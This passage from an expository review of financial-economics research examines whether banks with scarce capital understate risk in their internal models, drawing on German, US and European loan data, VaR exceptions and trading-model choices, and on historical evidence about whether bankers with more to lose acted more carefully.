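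Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the German evidence. German banks also expected to use their models later, yet their PDs for portfolios awaiting approval were, if anything, too high. It isn't clear why anticipation would make weak banks understate risk in the United States but have no visible effect in Germany. Perhaps only weakly capitalised banks lowered their PDs in advance. The German comparison of banks with more and less capital can't confirm this, because it left out the portfolios awaiting approval. Alternatively, something besides the wish to save capital may connect low PDs with low capital at the American banks.

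### Disagreement without a direction

Firestone and Rezende found much less consistent bias in PDs. They used a Federal Reserve survey from May 2011, in which nine large US banks gave their estimates for syndicated loans. They kept the 659 loans with estimates from at least two banks. The median PD was 0.36%. When two banks rated the same loan, their PDs differed by no more than 0.17 percentage points about half the time, but by over one percentage point in more than a tenth of cases.

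Most of this disagreement had no consistent direction. Only three of the other eight banks differed significantly from the median bank. Two reported PDs averaging 0.62 and 0.33 percentage points lower, and one reported PDs averaging 0.45 points higher.

Sample size may explain part of the contrast with Plosser and Santos. Firestone and Rezende had 1,795 observations, while Plosser and Santos had about 152,000, so Firestone and Rezende could have missed modest biases. The three differences they found are about as large as the biggest in the other study. Their results changed little when they left out a few very high PDs that could also have obscured the pattern. The borrowers also differed, as fewer than 2% of the loans in the survey went to private companies, for which Plosser and Santos found the strongest link with capital.

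The banks in the survey differed much more, and more consistently, in their LGDs. Seven of the eight differed significantly from the median bank, by as much as 13 percentage points below it and 17 above. If the median bank assigned a loan an LGD of 40.7%, the bank with the lowest estimates would assign 27.9% and the bank with the highest 58.1%. The bank with the highest estimates would therefore need about twice as much capital as the one with the lowest for an identical portfolio.

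Such gaps have many honest causes besides differences in skill at collecting bad debts. Banks have few defaulted loans from which to estimate recoveries. They also differ in how they count very small loans, which tend to have high loss rates, and in the interest rate they use to value money recovered years later. Firestone and Rezende believe that the rules allow many of these differences.

They also found that banks held smaller shares of loans to which they assigned higher LGDs, as one would expect if the banks believed their figures. But the same pattern would appear if banks lowered LGDs on their biggest holdings, where doing so saves the most capital, and the survey cannot distinguish the two explanations. Plosser and Santos found no link between LGDs and capital in their data, which is some evidence that banks believed their figures. If they did, the largest differences in required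 capital come from LGDs, the estimate least connected to scarce capital.

Berg and Koziol also found that the disagreement in Germany was mostly undirected, with consistent differences between banks explaining 5% of the variation. In the draft by Plosser and Santos, which uses US data, a bank's identity and the date together explain the same share of the variation in deviations measured in percentage points. Stepankova (2020), however, concluded in *Consistency of Banks' Internal Probability of Default Estimates* that a considerable part of the variance was systematic, especially in estimates for funds.

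A share of 5% can still matter for capital. Suppose a bank's PDs are 0.1 percentage points too low on every loan, in addition to random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On any one loan, the random error is usually larger than the bias. But over 1,000 loans of equal size, if the random errors are independent, they mostly cancel and leave a typical error of less than 0.02 points in the average, while the bias remains 0.1 points.

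### More recent European studies

The AnaCredit register lets researchers compare banks that lend to the same company across 20 countries. *Same same but different* (Behn and Couaillier, 2023) used up to 30 million observations from 2018 to 2022 to study provisions rather than regulatory PDs. Under the accounting standard IFRS 9, banks base provisions on their own loss forecasts. For the same company in the same quarter, a bank with one standard deviation more capital above its requirement set aside about 0.5 percentage points more of the loan.

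Banks with more spare capital also provisioned more before a borrower defaulted. Under the national accounting rules that some banks still used, the difference was smaller and appeared only after default. Behn and Couaillier suggest that banks were "provisioning as much as you can afford" and that the discretion in IFRS 9 made this easier. Provisions reduce capital, so heavy provisioning by itself would leave a bank with less spare capital and can't explain the link.

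This resembles the US finding, but the incentive differs slightly. A bank under the internal-ratings approach gains little capital from low provisions alone, because it must deduct from capital any amount by which provisions fall short of expected losses. The result is therefore better evidence that scarce capital affects banks' judgements in general than that it affects their regulatory PDs.

Two other studies suggest that banks bias their ratings for reasons besides capital requirements. In *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model*, Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022) found that German banks facing the new IFRS 9 rules gave better internal ratings to the same borrowers. In a 2021 working paper for the European Central Bank, Calza, Hey and colleagues compared banks' ratings with central banks' ratings of the same companies. Central banks are a useful benchmark because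 they don't save capital by rating a borrower as safe.

On average, the commercial banks were more cautious than the central banks. They were less cautious about the loans, especially large ones, that they used as collateral to borrow from the central banks. A shortage of liquidity partly explained this, but a shortage of capital did not. Banks may have deliberately rated these loans too favourably, or they may have chosen as collateral the loans that their models happened to rate too favourably.

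The pandemic tested whether internal models respond when borrowers get into trouble. *Lending in a Crisis under Model-Based Regulation* (Fiordelisi, Fusi and colleagues, 2026) used European supervisory data on large loans and found that PDs for the same company rose more at banks using internal models than at banks on the standardised approach. Higher PDs meant higher capital requirements, and among the banks with internal models, those closest to their minimum capital cut lending more. If these banks had been free to report whatever PDs suited them, they would have had less need to cut. So the models constrained banks with little spare capital to some extent, although a large rise in PDs doesn't show that the estimates reached the right level.

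### Safe borrowers or risky ones

Behn and colleagues expected banks to understate risk most for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos expected them to understate it most for risky ones. Each team found roughly what it expected. In the US data, one percentage point less capital was associated with an estimated probability of default about 0.15 percentage points lower for the riskiest third of loans, but only 0.02 points lower for the rest.

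Much of the conflict comes from the units. The US result is in percentage points, while the German result is understatement as a proportion of the PD. If a bank cuts every PD by a tenth, a safe borrower's PD falls from 0.1% to 0.09% and a risky borrower's from 5% to 4.5%. The second change is fifty times as large in percentage points.

A rough calculation suggests that something similar happened in the United States. Suppose the safer two thirds of loans had an average PD of 0.5%, which is plausible given the sample's median of 0.7%. The riskiest third must then have averaged about 6.5% for the overall average to be 2.5%. One point less capital would go with a PD about 2% lower for the risky loans and 3% lower for the others, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether these effects differ. In Germany, the understatement was also only mildly greater for safe companies once the researchers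 ranked companies by the average PD that all their lenders assigned them.

The theory that banks strategically understate risk can predict more understatement for either safe or risky borrowers, depending on what supervisors notice. Under the capital formula, banks save more by understating the risk of safe borrowers if supervisors notice changes in percentage points, but more with risky borrowers if supervisors notice proportional changes. For example, halving a 10% probability of default saves €3.66 of capital per €100 lent, more than four times as much as halving a probability of 0.1%.

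Plosser and Santos base their argument on the change in PD needed for a given saving, but a bank doesn't need to save the same amount on every loan. It would do better to understate PDs where doing so saves the most for a given chance of being caught, so their argument also works only if supervisors react mainly to proportional changes.

If banks cut PDs by about the same proportion for all borrowers, the result would fall between the two predictions. This could happen if supervisors paid some attention to both kinds of change, or if banks lowered PDs by moving borrowers up one grade on a rating scale with roughly proportional steps. The theory can therefore fit both studies. But if it can explain understatement among safe borrowers as well as among risky ones, neither pattern is evidence for it until someone establishes separately how supervisors decide which PDs to question.

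If weakly capitalised banks were proportionally more optimistic for any reason, honest or not, the gap between their estimates and other banks' would be larger in percentage points on risky loans. The stronger US result for those loans is therefore weak evidence about motive. The result for private companies may have the same weakness, if private companies were riskier than public ones. The fall in a bank's PDs when its own capital fell is better evidence, because it does not depend on which borrowers' risk the bank understated most.

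## Evidence across countries and from trading books

The German and American studies followed individual loans at a few dozen banks. Studies comparing banks across many countries partly support those findings, but their evidence is weaker because it comes from whole-bank accounts, which don't identify the borrowers. Stronger evidence comes from banks' forecasts of their trading losses, because a bank finds out within a day whether each forecast held.

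### Risk weights before and after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche studied 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. Supervisors approved all the banks for the internal-ratings approach between 2007 and 2010, but not all in the same year, so the researchers could compare each bank before and after approval while allowing for anything that affected every bank in a given year. They measured risk-weight density, which is risk-weighted assets divided by total assets.

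After approval, density fell by 0.029, from 0.515 to 0.486 for the average bank. This raised the bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital. The gain of 0.64 percentage points is about a third of the two percentage points that regulators argued over when they drafted the next set of rules, Basel III.

Lower risk weights aren't necessarily wrong. Mariathasan and Merrouche consider four explanations for the fall. Banks may have moved into safer assets, or their models may have measured risk better than the crude Basel I weights did. The models may also have underestimated risk by mistake, or banks may have chosen modelling assumptions that saved capital.

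It is hard to separate the first explanation from the last with data on whole banks. Suppose a bank's loans to companies have a risk weight of 80% and its mortgages have one of 20%. If the bank shifts €5 of every €100 of assets from companies to mortgages, its density falls by 0.03, about as much as in the study, even if every estimate is correct. The loan studies compare different banks' estimates for the same company, and a shift like this can't explain why those estimates differ.

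The researchers first controlled only for changes in a bank's total lending. When they added separate figures for corporate loans, residential loans and liquid assets, the sample shrank from as many as 597 yearly observations to 148, and the effect of approval was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when they removed the adjustment for each year, but the estimated effect of approval could then include anything that lowered risk weights at all banks after 2007. So a good deal of the average fall of 0.029 could reflect real changes in what banks owned rather than understated risk.

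### Weak banks, busy supervisors and failing banks

The case for manipulation depends on which banks' density fell most. Mariathasan and Merrouche found a significantly larger fall at weakly capitalised banks, even after allowing for the different kinds of loan. They counted a bank as weak if its ratio of core capital to total assets was less than one standard deviation above the average, so most of the sample counted as weak. The result was similar when they used the average as the cutoff.

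Approval also led weakly capitalised banks to hold less capital relative to their assets and pay more in dividends, while better capitalised banks added capital and paid out less. This fits the idea that the weak banks wanted to save capital. But the researchers regrouped the banks each year, which complicates the comparison, because a bank that had honestly arrived at lower risk weights could have run down its capital and joined the weak group as a result.

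Density fell more where supervision was weaker, as the strategic view predicts. It fell less in countries with stricter rules for outside auditors, as measured by a World Bank index that covers such things as whether auditors must report misconduct to the supervisor. It fell more where a supervisor had many banks with internal models to oversee. In the 2014 published version, Mariathasan and Merrouche describe the decline as particularly pronounced where the legal framework for supervision was weak.

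They argue that honest errors wouldn't depend on supervision, because an outsider is unlikely to know more about a bank's risks than the bank does. This seems too strong, since a supervisor who has seen dozens of models may well spot a flaw that one bank's staff have missed. With only 21 countries, it is also hard to rule out other differences between those with many such banks and those with few.

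The evidence on failing banks is more striking. Before they failed, banks that had not yet adopted internal models reported rising risk, as one would expect. Banks that had adopted them reported no such rise, and the weakly capitalised ones reported falling risk. The study counts a bank as failed if, between 2007 and 2010, it went bankrupt or the authorities nationalised it, gave it public capital or forced it into a merger.

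The models could have missed the approaching trouble whether or not banks understated risk deliberately. A model built on data from quiet years responds slowly when borrowers deteriorate, and a struggling bank may also lower its density by selling its riskiest assets. Neither readily explains why density fell only at the weakly capitalised banks with internal models.

Mariathasan and Merrouche tested for honest mistakes by looking at impaired loans, which a bank no longer expects to collect in full. If weak banks had just been using bad models, they should have made more bad loans after regulators approved those models. Instead, impaired loans rose at the better capitalised banks but not at the weak ones. The researchers note that weak banks may just have been slower to admit that a loan had gone bad. That would suggest a willingness to hide problems, but it would leave the quality of their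 models unknown.

In the first draft of their paper, Mariathasan and Merrouche found that, among banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted capital ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio when the danger of a crisis was low, but the leverage ratio was more reliable when the danger was high. Risk weights evidently contained useful information, but it was least useful when a crisis was likely, which is the situation banks hold capital for.

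### Mixed results from other bank-level studies

Vallascas and Hagendorff (2013), in *The Risk Sensitivity of Capital Requirements*, studied an international sample of large banks from 2000 to 2010 and found that risk-weighted assets corresponded poorly to a market measure of portfolio risk. They conclude that this allowed banks to build up capital buffers by underreporting risk. According to Mariathasan and Merrouche, Vallascas and Hagendorff's estimate of how much risk weights fell with internal models is also very close to 0.029.

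In a 2012 presentation of this work, Vallascas and Hagendorff cited an International Monetary Fund finding that banks that governments had to support with capital in 2008 and 2009 had reported higher regulatory capital ratios over the preceding decade than banks that needed no support. But for most of that decade, regulators, not banks, set the risk weights on loans. The finding is therefore good evidence that capital ratios can mislead, but much weaker evidence that banks biased their models.

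*Do European banks manipulate risk weights?* (2018), a study from the Politecnico di Milano, avoids some of the problems with whole-bank data. It uses 2013 figures that European authorities collected when they examined the books of 121 euro-area banks. The figures separate loans from other assets and break down lending by country and type of borrower, so the study can control for the share of loans in default in each portfolio. Banks that applied internal models to more of their lending had lower risk weights for a given share of defaulted loans.

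The pattern was strongest where outsiders would find risk hardest to judge. It appeared in loans to companies and households but not in loans to banks, insurers and other financial institutions. It also appeared in banks' lending at home but not abroad, and only where the supervisor was not both fully independent of government and protected from the banking industry. The study concludes that national supervisors were lenient towards their own banks. Banks could also have better data at home that justifies lower estimates there, but then it isn't clear why the supervisor's independence would matter.

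One study found evidence against the strategic view. Internal models lowered risk weights at banks with both low and high capital ratios, but by more at those with high ratios. The study suggests that banks were using their models to build capital buffers, and that its result differs from Mariathasan and Merrouche's because the earlier paper's data end before the stricter Basel III rules.

The conflict may also come from how each study measured capital. The Milan study measured it against risk-weighted assets and found the larger effect at strong banks, while Mariathasan and Merrouche measured it against total assets and found the larger effect at weak ones. Suppose two banks each have €100 of assets, but one has risk-weighted assets of €60 and the other €40. If both hold €6 of capital, their ratios of capital to risk-weighted assets are 10% and 15%, so the bank with low risk weights looks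 strong on the first measure. If both instead hold capital worth 10% of risk-weighted assets, their capital is 6% and 4% of total assets, so the bank with low risk weights looks weak on the second. Each measure tends to produce the result that its study reported, so neither result is much evidence of whether scarce capital led banks to understate risk.

### How regulators check trading models

A bank's trading book contains the shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives that it buys and sells for profit. The models used to set capital for these positions estimate value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the bank expects not to exceed on a given proportion of days. A bank with a 99% VaR of €23 million expects to lose more than that on only one day in a hundred.

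A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception. If the model is accurate, a bank should have about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, or 0.63 in a quarter. This expected number doesn't depend on how much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR. Shifts into safer or riskier assets, which complicate the studies of whole banks, therefore shouldn't affect the number of exceptions.

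The capital requirement is normally

capital = k × average 10-day VaR over the past 60 trading days

and most banks obtain the 10-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by √10. The multiplier k depends on how many exceptions the bank has had in the past year:

| Exceptions in the past year | Zone | Multiplier k | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | No special scrutiny |
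| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4 | The bank must show that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | The supervisor may suspend the model |

Suppose a bank's daily trading results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €10 million. Its 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or €23.3 million, and its capital requirement in the green zone is €221 million. If the bank assumes a standard deviation of only €8 million, it reports a VaR of €18.6 million and needs €177 million of capital, a saving of €44 million. But losses then exceed the reported VaR on 3.1% of days, so the bank should expect almost eight exceptions a year.

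A bank that understates its risk by 20% has roughly three times as many exceptions, and a supervisor would probably notice. Its chance of leaving the green zone within a year is about 89%, compared with 11% for a bank whose model is accurate.

The same proportional error in a loan book is much harder to detect. If a bank reports a default probability of 0.4% on 1,000 loans when the true figure is 0.5%, it will average five defaults a year instead of four. A supervisor who investigated whenever there were seven or more would wrongly suspect an honest bank 11% of the time, the same rate as with the trading model, but would catch the understatement only 24% of the time. Even the 24% assumes that defaults are independent. A recession causes many defaults at once, so a year of results from 1,000 loans is closer to one independent test than to 1,000.

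Deterrence also depends on the penalty, which is light. If the bank in the example reached the red zone, its capital requirement would rise to €236 million, only €15 million more than an honest bank would need. A bank that understated its VaR by more than 25% would need less capital than an honest one even with the highest multiplier, because 4 times three quarters of the true VaR equals 3 times the true VaR, which is what the honest bank must hold. The bank's main worry would then be losing permission to use its model. Using data on how banks revised their models, Sizova found that the actual penalties gave banks only weak incentives to improve those models and failed to deter misreporting.

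The penalty also comes late, so a bank short of capital can report a low VaR now and be penalized later, when its profits have recovered or new shares are easier to sell. It may also have few exceptions by luck. Any loss above the VaR is one exception, so a loss of ten times the VaR counts the same as one slightly above it.

### More exceptions after capital falls

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks' losses exceed their reported VaR more often when the banks are short of capital. They read the financial reports of 41 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample is 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013, covering the 16 commercial banks that disclosed enough about their VaR and exceptions at the 99% level.

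The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected 0.63, but the rate varied widely over time. From 2002 to 2006 they averaged only 0.09, so their models overstated risk in those years. The average rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and fell to 0.15 afterwards. The Swiss bank UBS had 25 exceptions in one quarter.

The researchers measured capital as shareholders' equity divided by total assets, instead of using the regulatory capital ratio, because a low VaR automatically raises that ratio. They adjusted for each bank's usual number of exceptions, to allow for lasting differences in skill, and for the average across all banks in that quarter, to allow for market turmoil. After also adjusting for size, profits and market volatility, they found that a bank with an equity ratio one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter.

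That is more than twice the sample average. Begley and colleagues calculate that a bank would have to understate its VaR by about 20% to produce that many extra exceptions, much as in the example above. But one standard deviation is a big change, equivalent to equity falling from 5.6% of assets to 3.4%. Most of these banks probably went through smaller changes, because part of the variation comes from lasting differences between them.

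The capital at stake was moderate. In 2008, VaR-based capital requirements averaged 4.1% of a bank's core capital, so understating VaR by a fifth would have freed less than 1% of core capital. For the bank with the largest requirement relative to its capital, it would have freed nearly 3%. Dividends are a better comparison, since a bank can also build capital by paying out less. For the average bank, the capital freed would have equaled about a tenth of a year's dividends.

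The link was stronger where banks would have gained more from understating risk. It was more than twice as strong at banks with large trading businesses as in the full sample. It was also almost twice as strong after a quarter in which the bank's share price fell by at least 5%, when selling new shares would have been harder.

### The step between the green and yellow zones

A bank might lose capital and have a bad model at the same time, so Begley and colleagues used the step in the penalty schedule between four exceptions and five to separate motive from model quality. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to report a cautious VaR, because one more could bring extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. Another exception does less harm to a bank with five, which already faces most of those penalties. But the difference between four and five could easily be luck, so there is no reason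 to expect model quality to differ sharply between the two groups.

An accurate model produces about one exception a quarter (more precisely, 0.63), so the researchers used each bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters to predict its zone at the end of the year. They expected banks with up to three exceptions to finish in the green zone and banks with four to eight to finish in the yellow zone. In the next quarter, the first group averaged 0.28 exceptions and the second 2.38. Among banks with two to seven earlier exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

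Low equity was also associated with a larger increase in exceptions in the yellow group than in the green one, although the difference fell just short of the usual level of statistical significance in the full sample. The difference grew as the researchers restricted the comparison to banks closer to the step. They found no comparable effect when they moved the step to artificial positions.

The design is clever, but the yellow group contains only 24 observations. A bank with a persistently bad model will also have many exceptions quarter after quarter, and with so few cases it's hard to tell a sudden jump at the step from a steady rise. The incentive isn't completely clear either, because a bank in the yellow zone might report more cautiously to get back to the green one.

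### Bad models or strategic ones

The financial crisis is the most serious problem for the study. Some banks were less prepared for it than others, so their models could have failed repeatedly in the same quarters they were losing capital. That would link low equity to exceptions even if no bank had tried to save capital.

The link between low equity and exceptions held in each of several further tests by Begley and colleagues. They left out 2007, when markets first became turbulent, to give banks time to update their models. They also left out the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They allowed for how many exceptions a bank had just had, as a sign that its model was out of date, and for the mix of assets in its trading book. They also allowed for how closely its share price followed the prices of mortgage securities, which were at the centre of the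 crisis. When they examined the banks individually, the link appeared at 70% of them, so a few extreme cases can't have produced it alone.

However, the link was no longer distinguishable from zero in the comparisons of each bank with itself when the sample excluded the third quarter of 2007 through the end of 2009. The link was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, when a bank with equity one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions. Timing alone can't distinguish the strategic view from the view that some banks had bad models, because a crisis is both when new capital is most expensive and when bad models fail.

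Banks estimate VaR from past price movements, so the VaR they report should rise after volatile periods in the markets. In another test, it rose less at banks with low equity. These banks may have used their freedom over volatility assumptions to keep VaR down, though the statistical evidence for this is rather weak.

The trading evidence is better than the international comparisons of risk weights because it compares a bank's own forecasts with the results. It shows that forecasts failed more often after the same bank had lost capital. The case that banks deliberately understated risk is reasonable but not conclusive, because it depends heavily on about ten quarters at 16 banks.

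### Which models weak banks choose

If banks understated trading risk on purpose, they must have done it through choices that their supervisors accepted. In *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) looked for these choices in what banks disclose about their models. A 2024 draft by the same researchers, which covers 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019, describes three of these choices in detail.

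The first choice is how to generate possible market movements. A bank can replay past price changes (historical simulation) or have a computer generate a wide range of random ones (Monte Carlo simulation). In the draft, Mariathasan and colleagues found that reported VaR was about 10% higher with Monte Carlo methods, by their most cautious estimate. It was 13% higher when banks scaled up a one-day VaR than when they calculated the 10-day figure directly, and 50% higher when they used more than the minimum of one year of past data.

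Banks with low equity were on average about 30% less likely to make the choices that lead to a higher VaR. These differences did not noticeably affect a bank's chance of a penalty. Banks that used Monte Carlo methods had 57% fewer exceptions, but in most periods the other banks still had too few to leave the green zone. A bank can have up to four exceptions a year without a penalty, and in calm markets it can lower its VaR considerably before it has that many.

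The 2026 version adds a more direct sign of understatement. Merrouche and colleagues found that banks with a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk to the regulator but had higher actual market risk. So safer trading books don't explain why these banks chose a simpler model.

Some of the estimates are less reliable. Only one of the 17 banks ever changed whether it used more than a year of data, so the 50% figure comes from comparing different banks and may reflect other differences between them. Banks with longer histories also had more exceptions, mainly because old data from calm years made their models slow to react to the crisis. Banks also have legitimate reasons to use historical simulation, which is easier to run and explain and requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution of losses.

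The draft also examined 252 model changes that supervisors had approved, about 60% of which lowered capital requirements. Banks with low equity were 12 to 14% less likely than others to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to move to a looser one. Mariathasan and colleagues suggest that weak banks applied for looser models more often and that supervisors rejected many of those applications. They can't confirm this because banks disclose only the changes that supervisors approved. In countries with more supervisors per bank, weak and strong banks chose more similar models.

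## Whether having more to lose made banks more careful

In both Germany and the United States, banks that were short of capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) than other lenders to the same company. This doesn't show how much the prospect of losses makes a bank more careful, because a bank short of capital gains more from a low risk estimate and its shareholders also have less of their own money at stake. Either could explain the low PDs. Making capital easier to raise would help if the cause is costly capital, but if the cause is the shareholders' small stake, owners or managers would have to bear more of the losses.

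The studies of trading losses and of risk weights across countries have the same problem, since they also compare banks with more and less equity. The German comparison between approved portfolios and those awaiting approval avoids it, because the same shareholders stood to lose from both. If the capital rules caused the difference in PDs, the shareholders' ordinary exposure to losses was not enough to stop banks from understating risk. But the comparison can't show whether banks would have understated risk more if their shareholders had had less to lose, because it didn't vary that exposure.

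Other researchers have compared banks whose owners or managers had more or less to lose. Most of them studied how much risk a bank took, rather than how well it understood that risk or how truthfully it reported it. A bank can know a borrower's risk and charge for it but still report a lower figure. The German interest rates suggest, though not conclusively, that some banks did this. Having more to lose should encourage careful lending more than truthful reporting, because the borrower's chance of default doesn't depend on what the bank reports.

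### Shareholders who could lose twice their investment

From 1817 until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe depositors and other creditors up to another $100.

Double liability increases what shareholders can lose without increasing the bank's capital. Suppose a bank has lent $100, of which $8 came from shareholders, and the face value of their shares is also $8. The bank becomes insolvent when losses exceed $8, whatever the liability rule. If losses reach $14, shareholders with ordinary limited liability lose $8 and depositors lose $6, while shareholders with double liability lose the whole $14. Raising the bank's capital to $14 would also have made shareholders bear the whole loss, but it would have let the bank survive losses of up to $14. So if banks with double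 liability failed less often, somebody must have behaved differently.

In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) found that banks failed less often when their shareholders had double liability rather than limited liability. They followed about 4,200 state-regulated banks through the Great Depression. Six states in the sample, including New Jersey and Virginia, had limited liability, and the researchers matched them with neighbouring states that had double liability. They compared banks of similar size within the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks responded to the crisis differently. They also required the matched areas to have similar failure rates among national banks. National banks had double liability everywhere, so their failure rates reflected local conditions.

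Banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to get into trouble, which the study defines as closing permanently or temporarily, being taken over, or having to replace lost capital. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over. Takeovers were a common way to deal with failing banks during the Depression, though a takeover isn't always a sign of failure.

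In 1928, before the Depression, banks with limited liability did not have more debt or less cash than banks with double liability. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that these banks may have made riskier loans, or taken more risks after their first losses. A third possibility they consider is that their depositors were quicker to withdraw money. If depositors did so only because shareholders offered them less protection, double liability prevented failures without making bankers more careful.

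*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) models two opposing effects of double liability. Double liability makes shareholders more cautious, but it also protects depositors, who then watch the bank less closely, so the bank may end up taking more risk or less. The paper tests this by comparing state and national banks in New York, where both had double liability, with those in New Jersey, where only the national banks did. All of them belonged to the Federal Reserve System and had to follow its rules.

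Anderson and colleagues found no sign that double liability made banks safer before the Depression. Between 1925 and 1929, banks with double liability held slightly less cash and equity than banks with limited liability, but the differences were not statistically significant. During the Depression, deposits shrank by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months at the limited-liability banks. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to depositors there lacking the protection of double liability. Aldunate and colleagues think it happened because those banks were in worse condition.

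Cash and equity are poor measures of how risky a bank's loans are, so the New York and New Jersey results don't rule out more careful lending under double liability. Earlier studies also disagree. According to Aldunate and colleagues, a 2001 study by Grossman found that between 1892 and 1930, states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises. Goodspeed (2019) found nearly the opposite before 1863, with more failures among limited-liability banks in the Panic of 1837. The study of 4,200 banks is more convincing than the state-level comparisons because it follows individual banks and matches them closely, but part of the 29% it found may be due to depositors.

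The effect of double liability also depends on who owns the shares. Bank managers and directors of the time typically held large stakes, so the people who approved the loans risked their own money. Many other shareholders had no part in running their bank but received demands for money during the Depression. Their resentment helped end double liability after 1933, when federal deposit insurance seemed to make it unnecessary.

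### Bankers who married before and after a law

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares New England banks between 1867 and 1880 whose managers personally had different amounts to lose. The region's states had introduced laws protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors, which limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Imagine two bankers who each own $10,000 and whose wives each brought another $10,000 to the marriage. If their banks fail with large debts, the banker who married before the law could lose all $20,000, while the one who married after it could lose only his own $10,000.

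Managers who had married after a law that reduced their liability ran banks that borrowed more relative to their capital and made riskier loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were greatest for the bankers whose liability the laws had reduced most. That pattern is hard to explain by age, although bankers who married later were presumably younger, and younger men may take more risks.

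This is some of the best evidence that bankers are more careful when they have more to lose. The marriage law changed how much the person making the decisions could lose, and it had nothing to do with the bank's cost of capital. But the size of the possible loss matters, and these bankers could lose their household's wealth, while a modern bank's shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares.

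### Future profits as a stake

If a bank closes, its owners also lose its future profits. Economists call the value of these profits the bank's franchise value or charter value. Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos (2018), in *Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives*, examined whether banks with little franchise value take more risk.

They focused on systematic risk, the risk that loans go bad when the whole economy does. Suppose a bank can choose between two groups of borrowers, both with an average default rate of 1% a year. In the first group, 1% default every year. In the second, 0.2% default in nine years out of ten and 8.2% in the tenth, a recession. If the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, the recession costs it 45 cents per €100 lent to the first group and €3.69 per €100 lent to the second. Lenders generally charge the second kind of borrower more, since the losses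 come at the worst time. But the capital requirement is the same for both groups if it depends only on ratings that measure the average chance of default.

In the model, a bank with low franchise value therefore prefers the second group and holds as little capital as it can. It collects the higher interest in good years, and in a severe recession the deposit insurer bears part of the loss. A bank with high franchise value has more reason to avoid risks that could close it.

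Among 165 US banks that took part in large syndicated loans, those with less capital chose loans with more systematic risk and higher interest rates than other loans with the same rating. The capital ratio again reflects both the cost of capital and the owners' stake. The researchers also estimated franchise value directly for a smaller group of banks, using their share prices and the price of insurance against their default. Banks with lower franchise value held assets with more systematic risk. This second result comes closer to testing the effect of what owners have to lose, but the estimates of franchise value and asset risk come from the same model and the same market prices, so an error in one could create a false link between them.

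A bank can take this risk without reporting anything false. It can correctly state a PD of 1% for every borrower and still have chosen the loans most likely to fail together. Truthful PDs wouldn't reveal that risk, but a larger stake might reduce it.

### Chief executives in the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 crisis, the chief executives of American banks had a great deal of their own money in their banks. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) covers 95 of them. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, and the typical executive's holdings were worth about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held $1,062 million and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million, and both banks collapsed in 2008.

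Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse in the crisis, though they should have done better if a large stake made executives careful. The researchers measured each executive's stake by how many dollars he gained when the share price rose by 1%. A stake one standard deviation larger, or nearly five times as large, went with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008, and with a return on equity 10.5 points lower. These comparisons allow for the bank's size, its market value relative to its book value, and its performance in 2006. The result for share returns also held without the investment banks, so it wasn't due to Cayne and Fuld.

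The finding is weaker than it sounds. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned was not reliably related to its share returns, nor were the percentages owned by the next four executives. Executives who spent years building an aggressive bank would also have accumulated valuable shares, and controlling for one year's performance may not account for those earlier years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude only that poor alignment between the interests of executives and shareholders can't be blamed for the banks' results.

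A shareholding also gives its owner more to gain as well as more to lose, whereas the double liability of the New England bankers only added to their possible losses. Shareholders with limited liability can profit from risks that are bad for depositors, and an executive whose interests match theirs has a reason to take those risks. This may be why larger stakes seem to have restrained bankers in the nineteenth century but not in 2008.

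Some evidence from the same crisis suggests that franchise value made banks careful. Banks whose market value was low relative to their book value, a sign of poor expected profits, did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these banks had less franchise value to protect and took more risk, although investors may just have noticed the banks' problems early. Banks with higher capital ratios did better, but more capital would help a bank in a crisis even if its managers were no more careful.

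### What the people with most to lose knew

The chief executives' trades show that they foresaw little of the crisis. If they had known in early 2007 that it was coming, they could have saved millions by selling their shares. But fewer than half of them traded in any quarter, and on average they sold about 2% of their holdings per quarter, which new grants of shares roughly replaced. In the quarter when Lehman failed, those who traded sold almost 10%, but much of the loss had already happened by then. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also searched for contracts protecting the executives against a fall in the share price, which the executives would have had to disclose by law, and found none.

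The average bank chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares worth $61.5 million at the end of 2006, but the median loss was $5.1 million. About 70% of the options granted before 2007 had an exercise price above the share price by the end of 2008, up from 12% two years earlier.

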